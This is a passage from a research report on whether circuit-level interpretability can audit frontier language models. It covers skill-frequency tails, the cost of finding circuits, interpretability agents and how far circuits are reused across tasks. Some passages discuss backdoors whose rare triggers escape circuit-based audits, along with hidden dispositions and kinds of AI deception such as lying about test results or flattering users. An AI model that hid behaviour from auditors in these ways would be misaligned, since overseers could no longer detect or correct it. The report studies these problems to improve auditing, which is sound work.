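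Together they make it hard to say what one entry on an auditor's list should be. Comparing the circuits' connections won't answer this, because in Rai and colleagues' data the typical overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. The auditor has to run each circuit on the other's prompts, which means almost a million transfer tests for a list of 1,000 circuits. Even these tests can mislead. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to their results, but a failure to transfer in one direction is still weak evidence of a second mechanism.

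An auditor doesn't need a unique circuit to explain a behaviour the model has, because any circuit that reproduces the behaviour shows one way the model can produce it. But to show that the model can't do something, the auditor has to rule out every way the model could do it, including backups like those that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads.

### Premise 3: a frontier model performs very many tasks, most of them rare

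*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to describe how a language model's skills are distributed. It proposes that during training, models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. In this theory, a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. As developers make models larger, average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. The theory explains this smooth curve as the average of many small jumps.

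Suppose we rank the skills by how often they are useful. In the model, the skill at rank k is useful on a share pₖ of the text:

pₖ = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues used this formula to calculate what a model with n skills still gets wrong. The same formula gives the share of behaviour that an auditor has not yet explained after finding circuits for the n most common skills. It is the sum of pₖ over all ranks above n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

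uncovered share ≈ n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

To make the uncovered share ten times smaller, the auditor has to multiply the number of circuits by 10^(1/α). The table gives results for illustrative values of α, assuming one circuit per skill.

| α (illustrative) | Circuits needed to leave 10% uncovered | Circuits needed to leave 1% uncovered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 61 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5,900 | 100 times |
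| 0.3 | 1,200 | 2.7 million | about 2,150 times |

At α = 1, a few researchers could finish the list. At α = 0.3, the first 1,200 circuits would explain 90% of behaviour, but finding them would be less than a thousandth of the work needed to reach 99%.

Nobody knows which value of α, if any, fits a frontier model. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss falls with size in the Pythia models and got an exponent of 0.083. If this were the auditor's α, even 90% coverage would require hundreds of billions of circuits, far more than the number of parameters in the largest of those models. But this calculation is wrong because it assumes infinitely many skills, and a real model has learned a finite number, which makes the tail considerably shorter. If α is 0.3 and the model has a million skills, reducing the uncovered share from 10% to 1% means going from about 850 circuits to about 160,000. That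 is a 190-fold increase, compared with 2,150-fold if the number of skills were infinite.

#### The evidence for the model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task to which their theory should apply. It had 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, with a sudden improvement on each one, while average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the familiar scaling curves, but not that natural language works the same way.

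For language, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and calculated how the model's weights would have to change to improve each prediction. They grouped tokens that called for similar changes, assuming that such tokens rely on the same machinery. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where a numbered sequence continued. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits their theory but would also fit many others.

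Later work supports parts of the picture. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of how data cluster, but its theory suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

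The most serious objection is that skills may not be separate units. Michaud and colleagues assumed that they are, and called this probably their riskiest assumption. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. If the theory is right, this means that most predictions draw on several skills, which would make an auditor's job harder. If a prediction needs five skills and the list covers each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the list covers all five only 59% of the time.

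Frequency is also a poor measure of risk. A backdoor that responds to one prompt in a billion adds almost nothing to the uncovered share, but it may be the most dangerous thing in the model. An auditor who works through the skills in order of frequency would reach it last. The remaining 1% of behaviour could contain nearly all of the risk or hardly any, and the auditor can't tell which from the coverage figure. This is a problem for the plan to list circuits task by task, but it also weakens the argument against that plan, because the unexplained tasks might be mostly harmless trivia.

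### Premise 4: circuits are costly to find and check

Finding the 75 copying circuits took Makou and colleagues about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), or about ten hours per circuit. At that rate, finding the 2.7 million circuits in the table's last row would occupy 3,000 GPUs for a year. A large AI company could afford this, but the models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a frontier model has far more connections to search. The estimate also covers only finding the circuits, and somebody would still have to work out what their components do.

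Theoretical results give reason to expect difficulty finding circuits in larger models. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treated the search for circuits as a family of mathematical problems. A typical problem is to find, for a given network and input, a set of at most u neurons that produces the same output on its own. They proved that many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

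Relaxing the problem often doesn't help. Many versions remain hard for shallow networks, and many have no efficient algorithm that gets close to the smallest circuit or succeeds with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues distinguished local circuits, which have to match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which have to match it on every possible input. An audit of untested behaviour would need global circuits, which can be harder to find.

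These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuits are hard to find in the networks people actually train. Companies routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Trained networks may have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They also think the failures of existing methods suggest that real cases are hard, but those failures could equally come from poor methods. The proofs also cover only networks made of MLP layers, so they don't settle how hard it is to find circuits made of whole attention heads and layers in a transformer.

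Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to be small. The whole network trivially reproduces its own behaviour, but it explains nothing. Adolfi and colleagues show that some less demanding tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that may contain superfluous neurons but includes at least one known "breaking point", a neuron whose removal destroys the behaviour. Such a neuron exists because the full network produces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so removing neurons one at a time must eventually stop it. Knowing a breaking point could help an auditor disable a behaviour they already know about, but it wouldn't tell them what else the network can do.

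#### Research agents could make circuits cheap

AI agents can now do much of the work of finding circuits, so the human labour required is falling quickly. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that searches for the connections in a circuit. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of agents that form hypotheses, choose from a library of 32 interpretability methods, run the experiments and check the results.

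Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how well agents explain a circuit that somebody has already found. They used 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so they could check the agents' explanations against the right ones. For each component, the agent observed its activity, proposed a function and tested the proposal by intervening on the component. The best model on each measure put 79% of components in the right one of five categories and described 83% of the tasks correctly. Written descriptions of individual components scored lower, averaging 0.59 out of 1 for the best model.

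The agents' first guesses were usually reasonable, and most failures came in testing those guesses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, for instance, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. The circuits were tiny, with about two components on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten components in a Llama 3 8B circuit for adding three numbers. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

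It is harder to tell whether an agent is right when nobody knows the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's results with six published analyses by human researchers, and warns that apparent agreement hides deeper problems with this kind of evaluation. One danger is that the agent remembers the published answer from its training data, so Khan and colleagues left out indirect object identification.

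If agents do become reliable and cheap, how much this helps depends on the length of the tail. At α = 1, a tenfold drop in the cost per circuit makes the uncovered share ten times smaller for the same budget. At α = 0.3, the same drop only halves the uncovered share, and even a thousandfold drop leaves an eighth of it. Cheap agents therefore seriously weaken the premise about cost, but they defeat the argument only if the tail is fairly short.

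These agents also don't yet supply the list of tasks. *MechRL* divides circuit discovery into choosing a behaviour and a dataset, deciding which components to treat as units, and searching for the connections. Its agent does only the search. In *Mechanist*, a human user describes the topic, and the agents start from there. Future agents may well propose behaviours to study, but they would have as much trouble as a human auditor in knowing which behaviours are missing.

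### Conclusion of the argument: would a list leave most of the risk unexamined?

If only a few behaviours are dangerous, a short list of circuits might cover most of the risk, even though it covers a tiny share of what the model does. An auditor doesn't need to know how a model rhymes or remembers capital cities. This is a better reply to the argument than saying that circuits could become easier to find, because it works however many rare behaviours the model has. But auditors have to identify the dangerous behaviours in advance.

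Auditors can study some dangers task by task. Developers already worry about help with weapons, attacks on computer systems and sabotage of their own research, and testers can write prompts that call for these abilities. Finding the circuit for one of these abilities might show how it works or which components to monitor.

Circuit discovery can't reveal a hidden disposition until someone finds prompts that bring it out. Rai and colleagues followed the usual practice of studying only tasks that a model performs with reasonable accuracy, because a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't show would explain nothing. When Makou and colleagues reversed their copying task so that the answer came before the repeated words, the model got every example wrong, so they had no behaviour from which to extract a circuit. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no prompts on which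 the behaviour appears, and so no dataset for the discovery method. Once the auditor knows the trigger, they have already found the backdoor, and the circuit can only help to explain or remove it.

Even a danger with a familiar name may not be a single task. "Deception" includes lying about a test result, flattering a user and hiding a loyalty to some government. A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B failed when the question was about the eighth object in a list instead of the first, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a circuit for one kind of deception covers the others without testing it. A list drawn up in advance also leaves out any danger that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, which is why untested behaviour is a concern.

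The argument is therefore strong against using a list of circuits to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour, but weaker against using circuits to examine particular dangerous behaviours that testers can already produce. Its premises do not establish that *most* of the risk stays unexamined. Nobody knows how risk is spread over rare behaviours, so even an auditor with a long list of circuits could not say how much had been missed.

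The calculation of how many circuits an audit needs also assumes that each skill must be analysed from scratch. Michaud and colleagues modelled quanta as independent, but suggested that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might make more sense. Work on one circuit could then help explain others, so whether the list is too long to complete depends on how much the circuits for different tasks have in common.

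## Whether circuits for different tasks share parts

Researchers who compare circuits from different tasks nearly always find some shared parts, but the overlap is harder to interpret. Two circuits may contain the same attention head because both tasks need the particular operation it performs, or because the model can do very little without it. An auditor could catalogue a particular operation and use it to predict what the model will do on new prompts, but could predict almost nothing from knowing only that every task needs a certain head.

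### Early evidence from small models

The best-known example of a reusable part is the induction head, whose role Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed "Ada" the first time and raises the logit of "Lovelace". This works for almost any pair of words, so it helps with any text that repeats itself, whether a novel, a table or a computer program. In 2023, Todd and colleagues described function vectors. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, a small number of attention heads produce a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream on a different prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

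These parts are small, and it was unclear whether models also reuse larger structures. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the colour task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The tasks look different, but both require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt and copy it. GPT-2 small was poor at the colour task, so the researchers used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after checking that it identifies indirect objects in much the same way as the small model.

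Of the 32 important heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, such as the second "John" or the second "pencil", and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in what happens between these two steps. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head directly lowers that name's logit. In the colour task, three other heads gather information about which object the question is about and steer the mover heads towards its colour.

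GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours on the table, so it evidently had trouble choosing the right one. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

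The accuracy gain from this repair is limited evidence of mechanism reuse, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads' effect in this task therefore matched what was predicted from the name task, as mechanism reuse requires.

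The 78% overlap is weak evidence of how much two tasks typically share, since the researchers chose tasks they expected to need similar steps. They also mention a published circuit for a task in which GPT-2 small has to produce a larger number than one given in the prompt. This circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

### Building new circuits from old ones

If circuits consist of reusable parts, researchers should be able to combine circuits for simple tasks into a circuit for another task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a 58-million-parameter model that they had trained to edit strings of symbols. The model learned ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, swapping its first and last symbols, and "echoing" its last symbol. They then found a circuit for each operation, containing 13% to 39% of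 the model's individual activations.

Circuits for different operations share more activations than chance would produce, and circuits for similar operations share the most. For most pairs of operations, 20–30% of the activations found in at least one of the two circuits were in both. This overlap was 36–42% among reversing, swapping and shifting, which all rearrange a string, and 46% between the two operations that join strings. Two random circuits that each kept 16% of the activations would overlap by about 9%.

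But circuits that overlapped heavily could still fail at each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing and swapping overlapped by 42%, yet the reversing circuit solved only 1% of swapping problems. The circuit for repeating a string solved 90% of copying problems, as expected since repeating involves copying, but the copying circuit solved no repeating problems. Mondorf and colleagues also found that average scores can make a circuit look more general than it is. The copying circuit matched the model's output on swapping problems with a score of 0.64 out of 1 across all positions, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers, because it still copied there.

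Merging circuits sometimes produced a new ability. The repeating circuit solved 6% of echo problems and the reversing circuit solved none, but the merged circuit solved 78%. The swapping and reversing circuits solved 7% and 0% of shifting problems separately, and 33% when merged. However, merging the reversing circuit with the repeating circuit reduced accuracy on reversing from 96% to 10%. The model itself also may not build echoing out of repeating and reversing. The full model could already echo almost perfectly, and the merged circuit may simply happen to include enough of the parts the full model uses to echo.

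In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) merged far more circuits. They started with 39 circuits from the speech model HuBERT, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. Simply pooling the circuits worked badly because dense circuits dominated sparse ones, and weights that one circuit needed sometimes harmed another. Instead, they went through the network one matrix at a time, replaced the circuits' separate versions with a common one, and kept the change only if it barely affected the detection of each sound. The resulting system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately. Of the matrices, 99.5% were shared by at least some sounds, and 30.3% were shared by all of them.

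The merging procedure created the sharing, so these percentages measure how much the circuits can share and still work, not how much they share in HuBERT on its own. Transcribing syllables is also a new ability only in a limited sense, because a separate circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system then puts the two detected sounds into a template that Wei and colleagues designed. The failure of simple pooling may be more useful to an auditor, because it suggests that the parts of this network interfere with each other when they run together.

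### Shared features in a commercial model

The best evidence that a large language model reuses parts across tasks comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features instead of neurons. They used it to trace which features influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the explanation by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

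To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It works like one entry in the column table of the adding machine described earlier. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, a period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a list of references, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

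The researchers then replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit became 8, as the new feature's role in plain arithmetic predicts. If the original feature had merely been necessary for the model to work properly, replacing it might have produced nonsense or an unrelated year.

A model also uses some of the same features for different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the right language each time. They had to make the new features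 several times stronger than normal for this to work, which put the model in an unusual state.

These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. The study shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some primitives, but not how much of the model's behaviour they account for.

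### A test on six tasks

To tell whether a shared part performs a particular operation, it helps to check whether tasks that don't need that operation also depend on the part. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with up to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

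They first found a separate circuit Cᵢ for each of 1,000 examples of a task, consisting of the 10% of units that mattered most to the answer. The task's circuit S then contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They measured how much of an individual circuit the task's circuit accounts for:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

The "reuse" metric compares examples of the same task, so it measures consistency and doesn't show whether different tasks use the same parts.

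For specificity, they disabled a circuit by setting its activations to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy. Let Δ(A, B) be the loss on task A when the circuit for task B is disabled. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average over the other tasks B of Δ(A, B)

Suppose a model's performance on addition falls by 60 percentage points when its addition circuit is disabled, and by an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is disabled instead. The difference is only 2 points, so the "addition circuit" is hardly more important to addition than the other circuits are.

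Li and Subramani ran these tests on whole components (attention heads and entire MLP layers) and on individual MLP neurons. They scored these units with two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both methods approximate the effect of activation patching by multiplying the change in a unit's activation by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that activation, but they estimate the sensitivity differently.

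| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent across examples, but disabling them damages other tasks about as much as their own. Disabling circuits made of neurons damages their own task far more than others, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

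The choice of method also affected the circuits, sometimes more than the choice of task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no shared units and 1 means identical circuits. Under EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Some overlap between circuits for different tasks is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains about 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22, however different the tasks are. In the Llama and Qwen models, MLP blocks made up a smaller share of the circuits but were still heavily overrepresented.

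For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components in both tasks' circuits from those in only one. For five of the six tasks, disabling the shared components did the most damage, and disabling the components specific to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was the exception, because disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks.

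These results don't contradict the case for reuse in GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, whereas much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks. But Li and Subramani show that an overlap figure like 78% can't establish a shared operation by itself. In GPT-2 Medium, the evidence for a shared operation comes from how the mover heads responded to the repair.

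### Primitives and general infrastructure

A primitive performs the same describable operation in many tasks. General infrastructure is whatever a model needs to do anything at all, such as turning tokens into a usable form or keeping track of their positions. A computer's power supply is infrastructure in this sense, because every program stops when it fails, but you can't learn what any program does by studying the power supply.

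Three experiments could help tell them apart:

| Experiment | Expected result for a primitive | Expected result for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the part | Tasks that need the operation suffer and other tasks don't | Nearly every task suffers |
| Swap in the part's activation from another prompt | The answer changes in a particular way that researchers can predict | The answer stays the same or becomes nonsense |
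| Describe the part's job using one task | The description predicts its effect on new tasks | Only a description too vague to predict anything fits every task |

The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku did well on both swapping and description, because its role in plain arithmetic correctly predicted which wrong year the model would give in the list of references. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium did well on description. The six-task study relied mainly on disabling components, and most of the shared ones behaved like infrastructure.

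Parts that several tasks use and others don't are better candidates for primitives than parts that all six tasks use. When every task uses a part, there is no task without it for comparison, so the results can't show whether the part is specific to one operation. Finding the better candidates requires many more than six tasks, along with a prediction, made before the experiment, of which tasks need the operation.

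Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama 3.2 3B, where 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further. Of the three attention heads, one directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing useful to attend to. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the "true" and "false" values in logic problems and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. This second head might be a primitive that finds the important words in a prompt and passes them on. But attention shows only where a head reads from, so somebody would have to change the head's output and measure the effect to learn what it does with these words.

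The shared MLP blocks might contain separate mechanisms for different tasks, rather than serving as primitives or infrastructure. Each block in Llama 3.2 3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block without using any of the same neurons. The neuron-level results suggest that this happens often. The circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for those for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. If tasks do use separate neurons within a block, a catalogue entry for the whole block would describe a collection of unrelated mechanisms.

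### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A model could also reuse parts so narrow that a catalogue of them would be enormous. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". Most of the details come from Llama 3 8B, whose arithmetic circuit consists mostly of MLP layers. About 200 neurons in each of its middle and later layers are enough to get the right answers.

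Each of these neurons tends to respond according to a simple rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them together can give 158 the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

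The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several unrelated rules support each answer. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, so another team might have sorted the neurons differently. The models also process a number like 226 as one token, and models that process one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

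This is good evidence against a single general procedure for arithmetic, but the rules are still reusable parts. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of different subtractions. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also served at least one other operation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines narrow rules, and it reuses at least one of them in citations and astronomical tables.

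However, the catalogue would be long even for basic arithmetic. If the 45% figure holds for the top 3,200 neurons of each operation, Llama 3 8B uses roughly 7,500 to 9,300 different neurons to add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers up to 1,000. An auditor might be able to group them, because many follow the same type of rule.

Narrow rules could also explain why so few neurons recurred in the six-task study. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 will appear in fewer than half of all subtractions, so it can't be part of the task's circuit as Li and Subramani define it. In the column machine described earlier, no table entry takes part in more than about 2% of two-digit sums, so its consistency score would be zero, the same as for the machine that stores every sum separately. Low consistency among neurons therefore shows that different examples use different neurons,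 but it provides little evidence about whether a model has primitives.

### The fractured representation hypothesis

A more pessimistic view is that ordinary training tends to produce several disconnected copies of the same ability. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network splits one concept, such as how to add numbers, into separate pieces that it uses in different contexts. "Entangled" means that abilities which should be independent affect each other. For instance, an image generator might be unable to change a person's hair colour without changing the leaves in the background. In this report's terms, a fractured network lacks mechanism reuse and an entangled one lacks near-decomposability.

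Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture by converting the position of every pixel into a colour. The picture shows the network's output for every input, so all of its behaviour is visible. Each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues used the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, to train other networks to reproduce these pictures. The trained networks produced nearly the same images as the bred ones, but in very different ways. In the network that visitors had bred to draw a butterfly, individual neurons showed simple, symmetrical patterns that matched the butterfly's shape. The patterns in the trained version were irregular and mostly lacked that symmetry. Changing a single weight was also more likely to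 alter the picture in a meaningful way in the bred networks than in the trained ones.

This shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee well-organised internals, even when researchers can check every input. But it is weak evidence about language models, because each network learned only a single picture. A language model learns from text in which the same facts and skills come up in many contexts, so it may gain much more from reusing parts. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the result extends to large models, and say that other training methods might avoid the problem.

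#### Replies and later tests

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a much clearer separation in small transformers. They generated training data from five independent random processes and gave every combination of outputs its own token, so the individual tokens did not reveal that there were five processes. A model that tracked all the combinations jointly would need 242 dimensions in its activations, while one that tracked each process separately would need 10. The trained models used about 10. They represented each process in its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, even when they had enough dimensions for the joint representation. When the processes were not fully independent, the models still represented them separately at first, although this made their predictions worse, and only later added dimensions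 to correct the error.

This counts against entanglement, at least for synthetic data with a clean structure. It is less relevant to fracture, because the experiment examined only where the model stored information about each process. Three of the five processes were of the same type, and a well-organised network might use the same machinery for all three, but the experiment didn't examine whether this model did.

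Two of the researchers who proposed the fracture hypothesis later helped develop a way to reduce fracture. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network when its activations were easy to compress. Networks trained this way drew the butterfly using more regular patterns. They also tested a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. With ordinary training, the model learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise to new ones. The added reward cut the typical number of steps needed to generalise to about a twelfth.

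Gradient descent can therefore produce regular internals, sometimes even without the extra reward, though after a long delay. During that delay, the model would pass any test drawn from its training data but fail on new problems. Sheppard and colleagues leave large language models to future work, and nobody seems to have tested the fracture hypothesis directly in one yet.

The indirect evidence from large models is mixed. Translations of the same paragraph activated more shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different alphabets. This suggests that larger models may be less fractured, at least across languages. But the same study also found duplication. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reached Austin both by first identifying Texas and by a shortcut directly from Dallas. Replacing the features for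 Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the route through Texas clearly mattered. An auditor who had explained only that route would still have missed the shortcut.

### What the evidence supports at each level of detail

Among whole components, attention heads provide the best evidence for primitives. Researchers have confirmed by intervention that some heads do the same job in different tasks that require similar steps. The detailed demonstrations come from small models such as GPT-2 Medium and from tasks that involve copying from the prompt. MLP blocks appear in the circuits for almost every task, but they are too large for this to show much about what the tasks have in common.

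At least in arithmetic, many individual neurons have roles that people can describe, and different operations share many of these neurons. Outside arithmetic, the six-task study found little overlap between the neurons that different tasks use most consistently. The study doesn't show whether tasks share neurons that each needs only occasionally, because its definition of a circuit excludes them.

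The most convincing individual examples of primitives are features from a deployed model, but systematic measurements are much less encouraging. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the increase came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits but roughly a tenth of the size.

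Even these circuits can be misleading. In indirect object identification, disabling the 256 features that recurred most often across examples had no effect on accuracy, but disabling the most important features for each example made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name varied from one example to the next. An auditor who catalogued only the recurring features would have missed how the model chose its answer.

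## Which units the primitives are made of

The unit used to catalogue primitives can change what a model seems to contain. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when they counted attention heads and MLP blocks, but barely overlapped when they counted neurons. An auditor therefore has to choose a unit before asking how many primitives a model has.

A good unit would be stable, describable and countable. A unit is stable if two teams analysing the same model both find it, and if it keeps the same function when the prompt changes or the developer trains the model further. It is describable if a short description predicts when it is active and what it does. Units are countable if the auditor knows how many there are. Without that number, the auditor may find no dangerous units only because the search stopped too early.

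Researchers have proposed three main candidates: the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, pieces of the model's weight matrices, and the model's neurons.

### Learned features

The researchers who train a sparse autoencoder choose how many entries its dictionary has. Anthropic compared this number to a knob that sets the resolution at which researchers see the model. One small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary for the same model had three base64 entries, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this division of one entry into several feature splitting.

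Splitting would do little harm if larger dictionaries only added detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

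One test of completeness moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which meant they added new information. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so there was no sign of a size at which the dictionary would be complete.

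Leask and colleagues tested whether entries were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first. It rewrote each of 49,152 entries as a combination of about four pieces from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The breakdown is incomplete, since the pieces accounted for 55% of the variance in the entries, but many entries are clearly not atomic.

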